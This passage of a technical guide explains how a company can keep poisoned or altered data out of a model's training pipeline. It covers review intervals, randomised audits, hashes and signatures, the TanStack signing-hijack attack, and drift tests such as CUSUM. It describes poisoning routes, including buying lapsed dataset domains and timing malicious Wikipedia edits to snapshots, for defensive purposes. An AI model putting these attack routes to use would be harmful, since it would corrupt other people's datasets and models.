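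A trigger does not have to lead to a full re-validation. For example, calling the weather firm on a number already in the register may be enough to confirm whether it really changed registrar.

Triggers catch changes faster than scheduled reviews do, but only changes that produce a detectable signal. PyPI's check misses a domain that changes hands without expiring, because PyPI assumes that both parties agreed to the transfer. Public warnings can also be slow. Among malicious domains that attackers had registered themselves, Mashood and Nabeel found that scanners detected 29.9% within a week of registration, but a tenth took more than 403 days. Some of those domains may have sat unused for months, so the figures may overstate how long attacks went unnoticed. A scheduled review also catches broken triggers, such as a domain monitor whose subscription has run out.

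Calendar reviews can be simple. Engineers who inspect ageing structures also choose between inspecting on fixed dates and inspecting when the risk of failure crosses a threshold. *Optimal adaptive inspection and maintenance planning for deteriorating structural systems* (2021) found that, for a single component, either rule performs about as well as much more elaborate optimisation. This result applies better to ageing sensors than to attackers, who may try to avoid inspection.

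### How long a compromise goes unnoticed

*Detection delay* is the time between a source going bad and the first alarm. Suppose the company relies only on scheduled reviews every T days, and each review catches an existing compromise with probability p.

If the source goes bad at a random moment, the next review is T/2 days away on average. That review may miss the problem. On average it takes 1/p reviews to catch it, and each one after the first adds another T days:

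mean delay = T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2)

The weather firm's 2,000 stations send about 50,000 hourly records a day. With a review every 90 days, the formula gives:

| Chance that a review catches the compromise (p) | Mean delay | Records accepted meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 days | 2.25 million |
| 0.8 | 67.5 days | 3.4 million |
| 0.5 | 135 days | 6.75 million |
| 0.25 | 315 days | 15.75 million |

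These are averages, and some compromises last much longer. When p is 0.5, one in eight survives three reviews and lasts at least 270 days.

Improving reviews can reduce the mean delay more than adding reviews. At p = 0.5, the mean delay is 135 days. Doubling the number of reviews cuts it to 67.5 days, while making each review catch everything cuts it to 45 days.

The formula also assumes, often wrongly, that a second review has the same chance of catching a fault as the first. If the baseline is faulty, a comparison against it will pass every time, and the fault can go undetected indefinitely. Changing the method between reviews, say from a statistical comparison to a visit to the station, guards against this. The formula also leaves out false alarms, which take up staff time and may interrupt a sound data feed. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes how mathematicians who study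 inspection usually count false alarms as a separate error.

### The cheapest interval

Frequent reviews cost money and rare ones leave the company exposed, so some interval between them costs least. Let c be the cost of one review, λ the number of compromises a source suffers per year on average, and L the loss per year while a compromise goes undetected. Measure T in years and take p = 1. The company makes 1/T reviews a year, and each compromise lasts T/2 on average:

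yearly cost = c/T + λLT/2

The first term falls as T grows and the second rises. The cost is lowest where the slope, −c/T² + λL/2, equals zero:

T = √(2c/(λL))

If a review costs $500, a source is compromised once in 20 years (λ = 0.05) and an undetected compromise costs $2 million a year, then T = √(1,000/100,000) = 0.1 years, or about 37 days. The company then spends $5,000 a year on reviews and loses an average of $5,000 a year to compromises. Quarterly reviews would raise the total from $10,000 to about $14,400.

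Maintenance engineers make the same trade-off. The method in *Dynamic Inspection Planning for Systems with Individually Repairable Components* (2019) balances the costs of inspecting and of replacing failed parts against the expected time between a hidden failure and the next inspection. It recalculates the interval after every inspection because older components fail more often. The same method might suit a web dataset whose domains keep lapsing.

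If each review catches a problem with probability p, the loss term becomes λLT(1/p − 1/2). With p = 0.5 and the other figures unchanged, the best interval shrinks to 21 days and the yearly cost rises to about $17,300. The company could pay up to $1,500 for a review that catches every problem and still do at least as well as with a $500 review that catches half.

The product λL puts the earlier ranking into numbers. With invented but plausible figures, and $500 for every review, the electricity company's sources might compare as follows:

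| Source | Compromises per year (λ) | Loss per year undetected (L) | Best interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather feed | 0.05 | $2,000,000 | 37 days |
| Volunteer event listings | 0.5 | $50,000 | 73 days |
| Government holiday calendar | 0.01 | $200,000 | 258 days |

The weather feed's λL is 50 times as large as the holiday calendar's, but the feed gets only about seven times as many reviews because review frequency grows with the square root of λL. The same proportions hold if a budget fixes the total number of reviews.

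### Where the assumptions fail

The company knows what a review costs and can estimate L, but it will rarely know λ. Suppose it has watched 20 sources for three years and found no compromise. The rule of three for zero events gives a 95% upper confidence bound on λ of 3/60, or 0.05 per source per year. The bound would be higher if the company had missed a compromise.

A rough estimate of λ is enough to choose between monthly and yearly reviews, but it isn't worth debating whether the interval should be 37 or 40 days. If the true λ is four times the estimate, the chosen interval is twice as long as it should be, and the yearly cost is only 25% above the minimum. A hundredfold error would multiply the cost by five.

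Attackers pose a different problem because they can plan around the review schedule. If they strike the day after each review, the mean delay is T instead of T/2, and the best interval in the example falls to 26 days. If they know the date of the next review and send clean data that day, p drops to nearly zero and no interval is short enough. Reviewers can counter this by examining stored deliveries from the whole period, not just a fresh sample from the source.

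The formula also assumes that harm builds up at a steady rate. That may suit a forecast that runs slightly low all winter, but sometimes the first bad file does all the damage. The loss is then the same whether the next review comes in two days or 90, and only a check before use can prevent it. Training falls between these cases. Poisoned files do no harm while they sit in storage, but they all affect the next model when the company retrains. A review just before retraining is therefore worth more than one just after, regardless of the regular schedule.

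### Random review dates

*FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models contests over timing as a game in which an attacker and a defender can each take control of a computer or password at any moment for a fee. Neither sees the other's moves until making one of their own. Each tries to be in control for as much of the time as possible while spending little on fees.

If the attacker learns nothing during the game, the defender's best choice among schedules with independent gaps between moves is to move at regular intervals from a random start. *BG-FlipIn* (2025) models regular security checks this way, with the first check at a random time within one interval and the rest at fixed intervals after it. *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (2015) proves that regular checks are also the best response to attacks at independent random times.

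If a defender moves on a regular schedule, an attacker who learns when the last move happened can move just afterwards and keep control almost all the time. Van Dijk and colleagues studied a random schedule against this attacker, in which the defender is equally likely to move at any moment, however long ago the last move was. They proved that the attacker's best reply is to move at regular intervals, which makes no use of what he has learned. They could not prove that the random schedule is the defender's best option, and a schedule with a fixed pause before each random wait did better in their experiments.

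Randomness has a price, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning for FlipIt Security Game* (2020) describes as a conflict between unpredictable timing and efficient spacing. When the gaps vary, a random moment is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one. If the gaps average T with standard deviation σ, the mean wait for the next review is (T/2)(1 + σ²/T²). For three schedules that all average one review every 90 days, with p = 1:

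| Schedule | Mean delay if the source goes bad at a random time | Time an attacker can count on after a review |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly every 90 days | 45 days | 90 days |
| A random gap between 45 and 135 days | 49 days | 45 days |
| A 1-in-90 chance every day | About 90 days | None |

The middle schedule seems the best compromise for most sources. It adds only four days to the delay for accidental faults and halves the time an attacker can rely on before the next review. An attacker who sees each review happen and strikes immediately afterwards still has an average of 90 days under all three schedules.

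Random timing also doesn't help much when attacks are cheap. *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*, by Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues, applies the game to work passwords, with a cost of $17 per reset and a value of $2 a day for control of an account. Resets every 90 days gave the defender a net loss against an attacker who learned the dates. Random resets gave a gain, but only about six cents a day if stealing a password cost $4, while the attacker made $1.77. Once the theft cost about $20, random resets every ten days on average made the attack unprofitable. The paper offers these figures only as an illustration, using prices from 2004 and 2008. They also overstate how well the defender of a data source would do, since a reset always restores control but a review may miss the intruder.

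Secrecy matters as much as randomness. Bowers and colleagues suggest making audit requests look like ordinary ones, so that a supplier can't tell when it is being audited. The electricity company can do part of the work more easily by checking files it has already stored, because the weather firm can't see those checks.

NSA and its partners also suggest that dataset publishers counter malicious edits timed for a snapshot by copying pages in an unpredictable, random order, or by freezing edits long enough for moderators to review them before release. Both methods force an attacker to keep a bad edit in place for longer, but they depend on moderators recognising it.

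A fixed number of visits can undo the benefit of random dates. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) analyses games in which the inspected party counts the inspector's visits, and the inspector has to keep randomising while any remain. If the weather firm's contract allows four site inspections a year and the fourth takes place in September, everyone at the firm knows that no inspector will come before January.

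## Verifying identity and integrity at each delivery

Scheduled and random reviews leave gaps of days or weeks, while the weather firm sends a new file every hour. The electricity company's server can check each file as soon as it arrives, before anyone examines the readings. It can check who sent the file, which version it is, whether its hash matches and whether its signature is valid, then log the results. These are source checks, so they cannot show whether the readings are correct.

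### The checks in order

The company's server first confirms the sender by checking a certificate from the weather firm's server, which shows that the machine belongs to the firm's domain. TLS, the encryption behind https addresses, then protects the file in transit. This proves that the file came from whoever controls the domain today, who may not be the firm the company approved. Carlini and colleagues obtained valid certificates for the lapsed domains they bought, so this check would have accepted anything they sent. Sharif also points out in a draft internet specification that TLS does not prevent changes to the file after the connection ends.

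Pinning means recording exactly which version the company approved and refusing any other. A name or a label such as "latest" identifies a version poorly because the publisher, or a stranger who has taken over the publisher's account, can attach it to new content. A hash, also called a digest, identifies the content itself. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes a signed record for each trained model that lists its datasets by version or digest. The record also contains the finished model's own digest, so nobody can pass the record off as another model's. Pinning proves that a version is the approved one, but it does not catch faults in that version, and the company will miss later corrections until it approves a new one. In an hourly feed, the company can pin only what should stay the same, such as the list of stations and the description of the columns.

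To compare hashes, the company computes H(x′), the hash of the file that arrived, and checks that it equals h, the hash of the original. Nobody knows how to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a match proves that the file has not changed since someone computed h. The check does not detect anything that went wrong before then. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, which New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) publishes jointly with agencies from seven other countries, gives the same warning about changes made before publication. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) dates the guidance's latest revision to March 2026.

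Hashes also fail if they cover the wrong thing or if nobody checks them. Carlini and colleagues found that one release of LAION-5B had hashes of each image's address and caption but not of the image itself, so an attacker could have replaced the image without changing the hash. Two older datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, supplied image hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset could check them, and PubFig users had to run a separate script for this. After the researchers contacted the maintainers of the ten datasets in their study, six began publishing SHA-256 hashes of their images. The researchers also added an option to img2dataset for checking these hashes.

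A Merkle tree reduces millions of record hashes to a single value, the root, by hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one remains. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) describes a tree for labelled sound recordings in which each record's hash also covers its label, so changing one label changes the root. The training program checks the root before loading any data and stops if it is wrong. Proving that one record belongs to a set of N takes about log₂N hashes, or 16 for the 50,000 records that the weather firm sends in a day.

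The company has no earlier hash to compare with a new hourly file, and an intruder who changed the file could also change a hash sent with it. A digital signature helps because it requires a private key that only the weather firm should have. *Sentry* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which the sender hashes the file and signs the hash, and the recipient hashes the file again and checks the signature against the result. A valid signature proves that someone able to use the key signed exactly this file. The check doesn't catch false readings that were already in the file when the firm signed it. Someone could also resend last January's file, whose signature is still valid, so the firm should include the date and hour in what it signs.

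*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), by the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, recommends deciding whose signatures to trust before checking any, because a script that accepts every valid signature would accept an attacker's. A signature protects a file only between signing and verification, so CoSAI also recommends signing as early as possible and verifying just before use. If each weather station signed its own readings, the signatures would reveal any changes made in the firm's offices, but a signature added later by the firm's export server would not. NSA and its partners recommend another check when a training run opens the stored data. If that check fails, engineers should stop the run and audit the whole database.

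For every file, accepted or rejected, the server writes the sender, version, hash, signature result and decision to an append-only log. Each entry contains the hash of the one before, so anyone who alters an old entry must also rewrite every later one. An outside party that keeps a copy of a recent hash can detect such a rewrite. The log shows what the company accepted and when, which will help it trace affected models after a failure, but it does not keep bad files out. Carlini and colleagues suggest that dataset publishers list every address, caption and hash in a similar public log, so that a compromised maintainer could not quietly give different users different versions.

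These checks take some computing time. *Building Trust in AI* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller) describes a trial at Intel Labs in which signed metadata, a log and secure hardware together added 6–8% to running time. The figure is only a rough guide, because Intel makes the hardware and the article gives few details of the workloads.

These checks protect a fixed dataset better than a continuing feed, as a comparison of possible changes after approval shows:

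| Change after approval | Fixed dataset, compared with a stored hash | Hourly feed, checked by signature |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger buys the domain | Caught | Caught, because the stranger has no key |
| Someone alters files on the host | Caught | Caught, unless the host also holds the key |
| An intruder takes over the signing process | Caught | Passes |
| The source's own supplier sends it bad readings | Caught if they alter the approved files | Passes |
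| The source changes its units | Caught | Passes |

### A valid signature from a hijacked maintainer

The best-documented recent case of a hijacked signing process involves software packages rather than data. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious files across 42 packages belonging to TanStack, a software project, on the public library npm. All carried valid signed records of their origin. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), from a project that sets standards for building software securely, explains how they did it:

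1. TanStack had an automatic job that ran code proposed by outsiders with the project's own privileges. The attacker submitted a change containing malicious code.
2. This code altered a cache, a store of saved files that TanStack's release job would later reuse.
3. When the release job ran, it loaded the altered files. The malicious code in them found the job's temporary identity token in the machine's memory, then used it to sign packages and publish them.

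The signed records for the TanStack packages listed the correct repository, release job and branch because the official release job had run, although with an attacker's code inside it. A user who checked the signature and confirmed that the packages came from that job would have accepted them. The attack then spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral.

CoSAI argues that signing makes coordinated attacks much harder, because attackers who want to hide their involvement must compromise several parties, such as the system that produces a file and the one that issues signing credentials. At TanStack, attackers only had to take over one release process, because it was already allowed to request credentials.

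The SLSA project says that stricter isolation would have blocked this route by preventing one job from altering another's cache or reaching its signing identity. The project is partly defending its own standard, but the argument is sound because npm's signed records meet the standard's second level for builds, and the standard requires isolation only at the third. Isolation would not help if the malicious code were already in the approved source code.

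Ordinary monitoring might also have caught the attack. Both release jobs ended with the status "failure", yet new packages appeared while they were running. SLSA estimates that an alert for this combination would have detected the attack within minutes. It also recommends independent rebuilders, who build the same source code on their own machines. If the build is reproducible, so that the same code always produces the same files, any difference between the rebuilt and published files reveals tampering.

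The weather firm could suffer a similar attack. Its export program collects readings, writes them to a file and requests a signature, so an intruder who alters the readings before that last step gets a valid signature on false data. Keeping the signing key in a separate device prevents the intruder from copying it, but the device will still sign whatever the export program sends.

The electricity company can check for anything unusual, such as two signed files for the same hour. It could also get raw readings directly from a few stations and repeat the firm's processing, much as a rebuilder does. For software and fixed datasets, pinning gives some protection. A user who had pinned an earlier TanStack release would have received the malicious one only after choosing to update, and by then someone might have reported it.

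### Content credentials and signed datasets

Content credentials, the signed metadata attached to some media files, can record who made a file, with what tool, and how it was edited afterwards. A hash only shows whether two copies differ, while a credential might record that a newspaper cropped a picture. NCSC-NZ cites content credentials as an example of newer methods meant to make every change since a dataset's creation visible.

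A valid credential proves that a particular signer attached the statements to the file, but the statements can still be false if the signer lied or an intruder used the signer's account. A missing credential is weak evidence of tampering because creators add credentials voluntarily. The Intel team used C2PA, the standard behind these credentials, for metadata about a training pipeline, so the standard could also describe tables of temperature readings.

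Publishers have been slower to sign datasets than models. In April 2025, Google (2025) described datasets as a future extension of its model signing work. In June, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented a format that can include them. It uses one signature to cover a manifest, which lists the files and a hash for each. In July, the SciPy talk *From Model to Trust* (2025) also extended the method to datasets.

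Reported use of signing mostly involves models. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all its own models in its public catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) reports that Google's Kaggle, a site for sharing models and datasets, has also adopted the format. In September 2025, CoSAI still expected other files, including datasets, to follow "once the software components are in place". The 2026 papers on signing or logging dataset hashes describe proposed designs, and large public datasets that their publishers routinely sign are hard to find.

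Many of these signatures rely on Sigstore, a service that issues short-lived certificates to publishers who log in and records their signatures in a public log. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) notes that the log records who signed a file but not which site distributed it. If the weather firm also sold its files through a reseller, copies from either source would have identical signatures, so the company would need its own record of where it got each copy.

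For now, a company should expect outside datasets to arrive unsigned. It can sign its own manifest when it approves a dataset, which will reveal later changes to its copy but not earlier tampering.

### The cost of strict hashing

A hash check rejects harmless changes along with harmful ones. Carlini and colleagues measured the cost using Conceptual Captions 3M, or CC-3M, because they had the original images from a 2018 download. They downloaded the same addresses again in 2023:

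| | Images | Share of the original dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 3.3 million | 100% |
| Still online | 2.9 million | 88% |
| Still online with a matching hash | 1.1 million | 33% |

Users had already lost 0.4 million images that were no longer online. Strict hashing would discard another 1.8 million, or 62% of those still available. The remaining sample may also be skewed, since people who maintain their websites are probably more likely to resize or replace pictures than people who have abandoned theirs.

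The benefit is harder to measure. When the researchers searched CC-3M for real attacks, comparing images by appearance found only the squatter who served advertisements. Comparing exact hashes added two domains that seemed to have been bought again, but both still belonged to their original owners, who had let the registrations lapse and re-encoded the images.

Exact comparison therefore found no attack that the looser method had missed. This doesn't show that the looser method is safe, because apparently nobody had attacked the dataset. The squatter had no reason to disguise his advertisements, but a careful attacker would disguise malicious data.

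The looser method for single images is often a perceptual hash, a short code computed from an image's broad pattern, such as its light and dark areas. Resizing an image hardly changes this code, so the software accepts any image whose code is close enough to the original's. But many different images can have nearly the same code. An attacker can run the same software privately, make small changes to a harmful image and keep those that bring its code closer to the original's, until the software would accept it. This does not work with SHA-256, because any small change produces a completely different hash, so the attacker can't tell which changes bring the image closer to a match. The COYO-700M dataset includes perceptual hashes, which help identify harmless edits, but Carlini and colleagues think they would not meaningfully prevent poisoning.

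As a compromise, a dataset user could discard an image only if both its hash and its domain's registration date have changed. This would probably keep most of the 1.8 million images while rejecting the squatter's advertisements. It would miss images replaced by someone who broke into the site, because the registration date would stay the same, so it suits a large general collection better than a small dataset for a critical task.

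Approximate methods for whole datasets have a similar weakness. Trail of Bits' *Datasig* (2025) describes a fingerprint of 400 short hashes that estimates how many items two datasets share, with an error of about 5%. This is useful for recognising a new edition of a known dataset, but it can miss small changes. The probability that each hash matches is the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items across both datasets. If an attacker replaces 0.01% of the items, that probability is about 99.98%, so the chance that all 400 hashes still match and the fingerprint misses the attack is 0.9998⁴⁰⁰, or about 92%.

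### Sources that are meant to change

A stored hash is little help with Wikipedia, a weather feed or a list of upcoming concerts, because their content is supposed to change. The company can use one or more of four other methods.

The company can store its own snapshot of the data and train only on that. Later changes at the source then cannot affect the model, and reviewers have a fixed copy to examine. Storage can be a serious obstacle, since the images in LAION-5B take up several hundred terabytes. The snapshot also keeps any bad content it started with, and it gradually goes out of date.

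The company can hold new material until other people have had time to find and correct mistakes. Carlini and colleagues propose that Wikipedia copy an article, wait, and then apply only the corrections that trusted moderators made in the meantime. They exclude other edits because an attacker could otherwise delete good text during the wait.

An estimate from English Wikipedia's edit history suggests that lengthening the window for reverting edits from five minutes to a day would raise the share of reverted edits from 50% to 90%. The share of vandalism that survives would fall from 50% to 10%. The estimate is based on the timing of edits that editors eventually reversed, so it leaves out vandalism that nobody noticed.

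The electricity company needs each temperature file immediately to forecast that night's demand, but it can wait a month before adding the file to the training set. By then the weather firm may have corrected its errors or reported a break-in.

**Randomise collection times.** Suppose Wikipedia copied its articles in random order over 24 hours. Carlini and colleagues put the average time to detect vandalism at 2.5 hours. An edit that lasts that long has about a 10% chance of still being there when its article is copied:

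share protected = 1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 90%

Protection is weaker for articles that few people watch, and it fails if an attacker uses many accounts to keep restoring an edit. For the concert listings, the company could collect the page at two random times and accept only entries that appear in both copies.

**Require agreement.** The company can admit a reading only if independent sources support it. Suppose three nearby stations each have a 5% chance of being compromised at a given time, and the company requires two of them to agree. Bad data can then get in only if at least two are compromised:

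3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

The calculation assumes that the stations fail independently. If one small operator runs all three, a single break-in could compromise them all, and the risk goes back to about 5%. Similarly, a comment campaign on the web can look like broad agreement if the company only counts sites, so it also has to check who could have written each copy.

Requiring sources to agree also excludes some correct data. A frost in one valley may register at only one station, and a rare photograph may appear on only one website. The company could hold such items for a person to examine instead of rejecting them automatically.

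## Detecting abrupt shifts in a feed

A file with a valid signature can still contain temperatures in the wrong unit. To notice this, the electricity company has to measure what each delivery contains and compare the results with the weather firm's baseline. The comparison can show that something changed, though usually not why.

### What to measure

Some measurements have an exact expected value, so a single check is enough to detect an error, such as a file that arrives with nine columns instead of eight. Most other measurements vary from day to day, and the company has to know by how much before it can call a value unusual.

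| Measurement | Example | What a sudden change may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | About 2,000 temperature records an hour | Stations have gone silent, or a file arrived twice |
| Arrival time | Files come within ten minutes of the hour | The firm has moved to a new server or supplier |
| Schema | Same columns and data types in every file | The firm has changed its export program |
| Missing values | About 1% of readings | A group of sensors has failed |
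| Duplicates | Few stations repeat a reading for hours | Thermometers are stuck, or someone is copying old data |
| Label rate | Share of hours that the firm marks as "frost" | The firm has redefined frost, or someone has altered the labels |
| Numeric distribution | Average, spread and shape of the temperatures | Units have changed, or sensors have been replaced |
| Text or image embeddings | Descriptions in the event listings | Advertisements have replaced the listings |
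| Disagreement | Difference from a neighbouring station | One of the two stations is wrong |

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text or image, so that similar items get similar numbers. Embeddings let the company apply statistical tests to material that has no numeric columns.

A sudden improvement in a data source can signal a problem, just as a sudden decline can, although people who monitor a model's errors usually care only about increases. If a thermometer that used to differ from its neighbour by half a degree suddenly matches it exactly, somebody may be copying one reading into both columns.

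### A baseline that allows for seasons

Suppose January readings at one station average 5°C, with a standard deviation of 4 degrees. If the weather firm switches to Fahrenheit in January, an ordinary reading of 5 arrives as 41. Because 41°C is a plausible summer temperature, a check against the whole year's range would accept it. A check against January readings alone would flag it, since it is nine standard deviations above their average.

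One simple seasonal baseline uses past values from the same hour of the day and the same time of year. For noon on 20 January, the company could take the noon readings from 5 January to 4 February in each of the last three years, which gives 93 values. Their median is the expected value m. The company also computes a spread s, preferably from the typical distance to the median, because a few faulty readings in the history barely affect it. Each new reading x then becomes a score:

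z = (x − m)/s

A score of 2 means the same thing in January and July, so the company can use one alarm threshold all year. Measurements that follow human habits, such as the number of event listings, also need separate baselines for weekends and public holidays.

A heatwave will still produce high scores at every station. The difference between two neighbouring stations is more useful, because both warm together and the weather mostly cancels out. As with the agreement checks on each delivery, the stations should belong to different operators. Identifying which station is wrong requires a third one for comparison.

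The company must then decide whether to keep the baseline fixed or update it. A fixed baseline slowly goes out of date, but if every new delivery updates it, whatever the source sends gradually counts as normal, including slow manipulation. A reasonable compromise is to keep the original baseline and add newer data to a second version only after re-validation. Both versions belong in the source register, along with known seasonal patterns. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025), a review of 94 studies of monitoring by Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, describes how organisations often leave such knowledge in chat threads, old documents and individual engineers' heads.

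### Comparing one batch with another

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two samples of one numeric column. Let F(x) be the share of baseline readings at or below x, and G(x) the same share for the new readings. The test uses the largest gap between the two:

D = max |F(x) − G(x)|

If 30% of the baseline readings and 50% of the new ones are at or below 4 degrees, D is at least 0.2. With n readings in one sample and m in the other, the gap is statistically significant at the 5% level when

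D > 1.36 √((n + m)/(nm))

With 100 readings in each sample, this threshold is 0.19. With a million in each, it is 0.0019, so a gap of 0.002 counts as significant. If temperatures follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 degrees, shifting every reading by 0.04 degrees produces a gap of that size. The shift may be real, but it would make no practical difference to a demand forecast.

The company therefore has to decide separately how large a change matters. If one degree is the smallest error that harms the forecast, the corresponding gap is about 0.05, and the alarm should go off only when the gap is both statistically significant and larger than 0.05. Engineers often write such rules informally. Leest and colleagues give the example of an alert when the share of premium accounts changes by more than ten percent.

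The population stability index, or PSI, measures the size of a change directly. It divides a column into bins and compares the share of records in each bin, with p for the baseline and q for the new data:

PSI = Σ (q − p) ln(q/p)

Many companies treat a population stability index (PSI) above 0.2 as a serious change. This threshold is the same for any sample size, which works for very large samples but can cause false alarms with small ones. If nothing has changed and the baseline is large, chance alone produces an average PSI of roughly (number of bins − 1)/n, where n is the number of new records. With ten bins and 50 new records, that average is 0.18, just below the threshold.

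Both methods look at one column at a time. Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, can compare whole records or embeddings. It starts with a measure of similarity between two items a and b, commonly

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/(2w²))

where ‖a − b‖ is the distance between them and w sets how close they must be to count as similar. Then, with x and x′ from the baseline and y and y′ from the new data,

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

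If the two samples have the same distribution, baseline items resemble new items as much as they resemble each other, and the result is close to zero. The software estimates how large a result chance could produce by mixing the samples, splitting them at random and recalculating, perhaps 100 times.

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, compared these methods on a census dataset with 14 columns. He first drew a random batch for each of 30 simulated days with no real change and counted the days with a false alarm. In a second experiment, he gradually shifted the age column by 5 to 20 years over ten days, using 200 records a day. He repeated both experiments five times.

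| Method | False-alarm days in 30, with 50 records a day | False-alarm days in 30, with 200 records a day | Days flagged during a 5-year shift | Days flagged during a 20-year shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30 | 1.6 | 40% | 84% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.4 | 0.2 | 30% | 90% |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

MMD missed even the largest shift, probably because the 13 unchanged columns dominated the distances between records. The software's default w may also have been poor. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov results look good, but the false-alarm counts are oddly low. A single test at the 5% level should give about 1.5 false-alarm days in 30, and testing 14 columns should give more, so Singh's alarm rule was probably stricter than the nominal 5%. The PSI result is easier to trust because it agrees with the arithmetic for small samples.

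### Adding up evidence over time

A daily batch test uses only that day's data, so a moderate shift that falls just short of the threshold every day for two weeks raises no alarm. Sequential tests combine evidence across days, so they can detect such a shift.

The best known is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. It starts at S = 0 and updates S with each new score z:

S = max(0, S + z − k)

The company raises an alarm when the sum S exceeds the threshold h. Subtracting the allowance k at every step pulls the sum back towards zero when the feed shows only ordinary variation. The usual choice for k is half the shift, in standard deviations, that the company wants to detect quickly.

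*Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, from an online textbook on quality control, works through 15 simulated measurements with a standard deviation of 5. The first seven come from a process with an average of 50, which then rises to 56.6. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the sum develops like this around the change:

| Measurement | Value | z | New sum S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7th | 52.5 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
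| 8th (first after the change) | 59.8 | 1.95 | 0.14 + 1.95 − 0.5 = 1.59 |
| 9th | 59.5 | 1.89 | 1.59 + 1.89 − 0.5 = 2.98 |
| 10th | 59.3 | 1.86 | 2.98 + 1.86 − 0.5 = 4.34 |
| 11th | 55.7 | 1.14 | 4.34 + 1.14 − 0.5 = 4.98 |
| 12th | 57.2 | 1.43 | 4.98 + 1.43 − 0.5 = 5.91, alarm |

The alarm comes at the fifth measurement after the change. None of the 15 values is more than three standard deviations from 50, so a simple limit at that distance would have missed the change.

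This sum detects only rises, so the company runs a second one with −z in place of z to detect falls. Published tables give the average number of steps before an alarm. They are easy to misread because the average time between false alarms is about twice as long for a single sum as for the pair. For k = 0.5 and h = 5, tables from the statistical software company SAS give 931 steps for a single sum and 465 for the pair. Both take an average of 10.4 steps to detect a shift of one standard deviation.

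The textbook compares the pair with a simple limit at three standard deviations:

| Size of shift, in standard deviations | Average steps to an alarm, CUSUM pair | Average steps to an alarm, simple limit |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 465 | 370 |
| 0.5 | 38 | 155 |
| 1 | 10.4 | 43.9 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 1.0 |

CUSUM detects small shifts much faster than a simple limit does and large shifts slightly more slowly, so quality engineers often run both. A switch to Fahrenheit would exceed the simple limit in the first file, but detecting a thermometer that reads slightly high after a repair requires CUSUM.

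The choice of measurement can matter more than the choice of test. Suppose a station's thermometer starts reading two degrees too high. If its daily average normally has a standard deviation of 4 degrees around the seasonal baseline, the fault is a shift of 0.5 standard deviations and takes about 38 days to detect. If the difference from a neighbouring station has a standard deviation of only 0.8 degrees, the same fault is a shift of 2.5 standard deviations and takes about three days to detect.

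After an alarm and a repair, the company can restart both sums at h/2 instead of zero. According to the textbook, this cuts the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 steps to 6.35, while the time between false alarms falls only from 465 steps to 430. This restart suits a source that has just come back into use and may not be fully fixed.

The tables apply to scores that are independent, follow a bell curve and have a known average and spread. Hourly temperatures are far from independent, since a warm hour usually follows another warm hour, so false alarms come sooner than the tables predict. Daily averages of the differences between stations are closer to independent. The company can also run CUSUM over a clean stretch of stored data and raise h until the false-alarm rate is acceptable.

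The Page–Hinkley test works much like CUSUM but doesn't need a known average. It compares each value x with the running average x̄ of everything so far, and subtracts a small allowance d:

P = previous P + x − x̄ − d

The method raises an alarm when P rises more than a set amount above its lowest value so far. It doesn't need a baseline, which is convenient for a new source. But after a shift, the running average gradually moves towards the new level, so the signal weakens if the alarm doesn't come quickly.

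ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, keeps a window of recent values and tries many ways of splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ too much, it reports a change and drops the older part. For values between 0 and 1, with a older values and b newer ones, the basic version requires a difference of at least

√(½ (1/a + 1/b) ln(4(a + b)/δ))

where δ controls how often the test may be wrong. With δ = 0.002 and 100 values in each part, the averages must differ by 0.36. With 200 in each part, a difference of 0.26 is enough. ADWIN can therefore detect a large change quickly and a small one after more data, and nobody has to choose the window's length in advance.

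### False alarms from a thousand charts

If the company has 100 sources and tracks ten measurements for each, it runs 1,000 pairs of sums. With one step a day and h = 5, these produce 1,000/465, or about 2.2, false alarms a day. Checking only for rises would reduce this to about 1.1. Either rate could lead engineers to stop reading the alarms.

The simplest remedy is to raise h, using the SAS tables:

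| h | False alarms a day from 1,000 pairs | Steps to detect a shift of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.0 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 10.4 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 12.4 |

Each extra unit of h cuts false alarms by almost two-thirds and adds two steps of delay. By a standard approximation, the company would need h of about 11.6 to limit false alarms to one a year across all 1,000 pairs, and the average delay would rise to about 24 days. This tradeoff seems good for slow, unimportant sources, but the weather feed may need a lower threshold.

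Batch tests also raise false alarms. A thousand daily tests at the 5% level give about 50 a day. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, here to 0.00005, which keeps the chance of any false alarm on a given day to at most 5%. But a measurement then has to be about 4.1 standard deviations from normal to raise an alarm, instead of 2. Singh's paper says the correction substantially reduced false alarms, but its detailed results list identical counts with and without it, so the experiment is no evidence for the correction.

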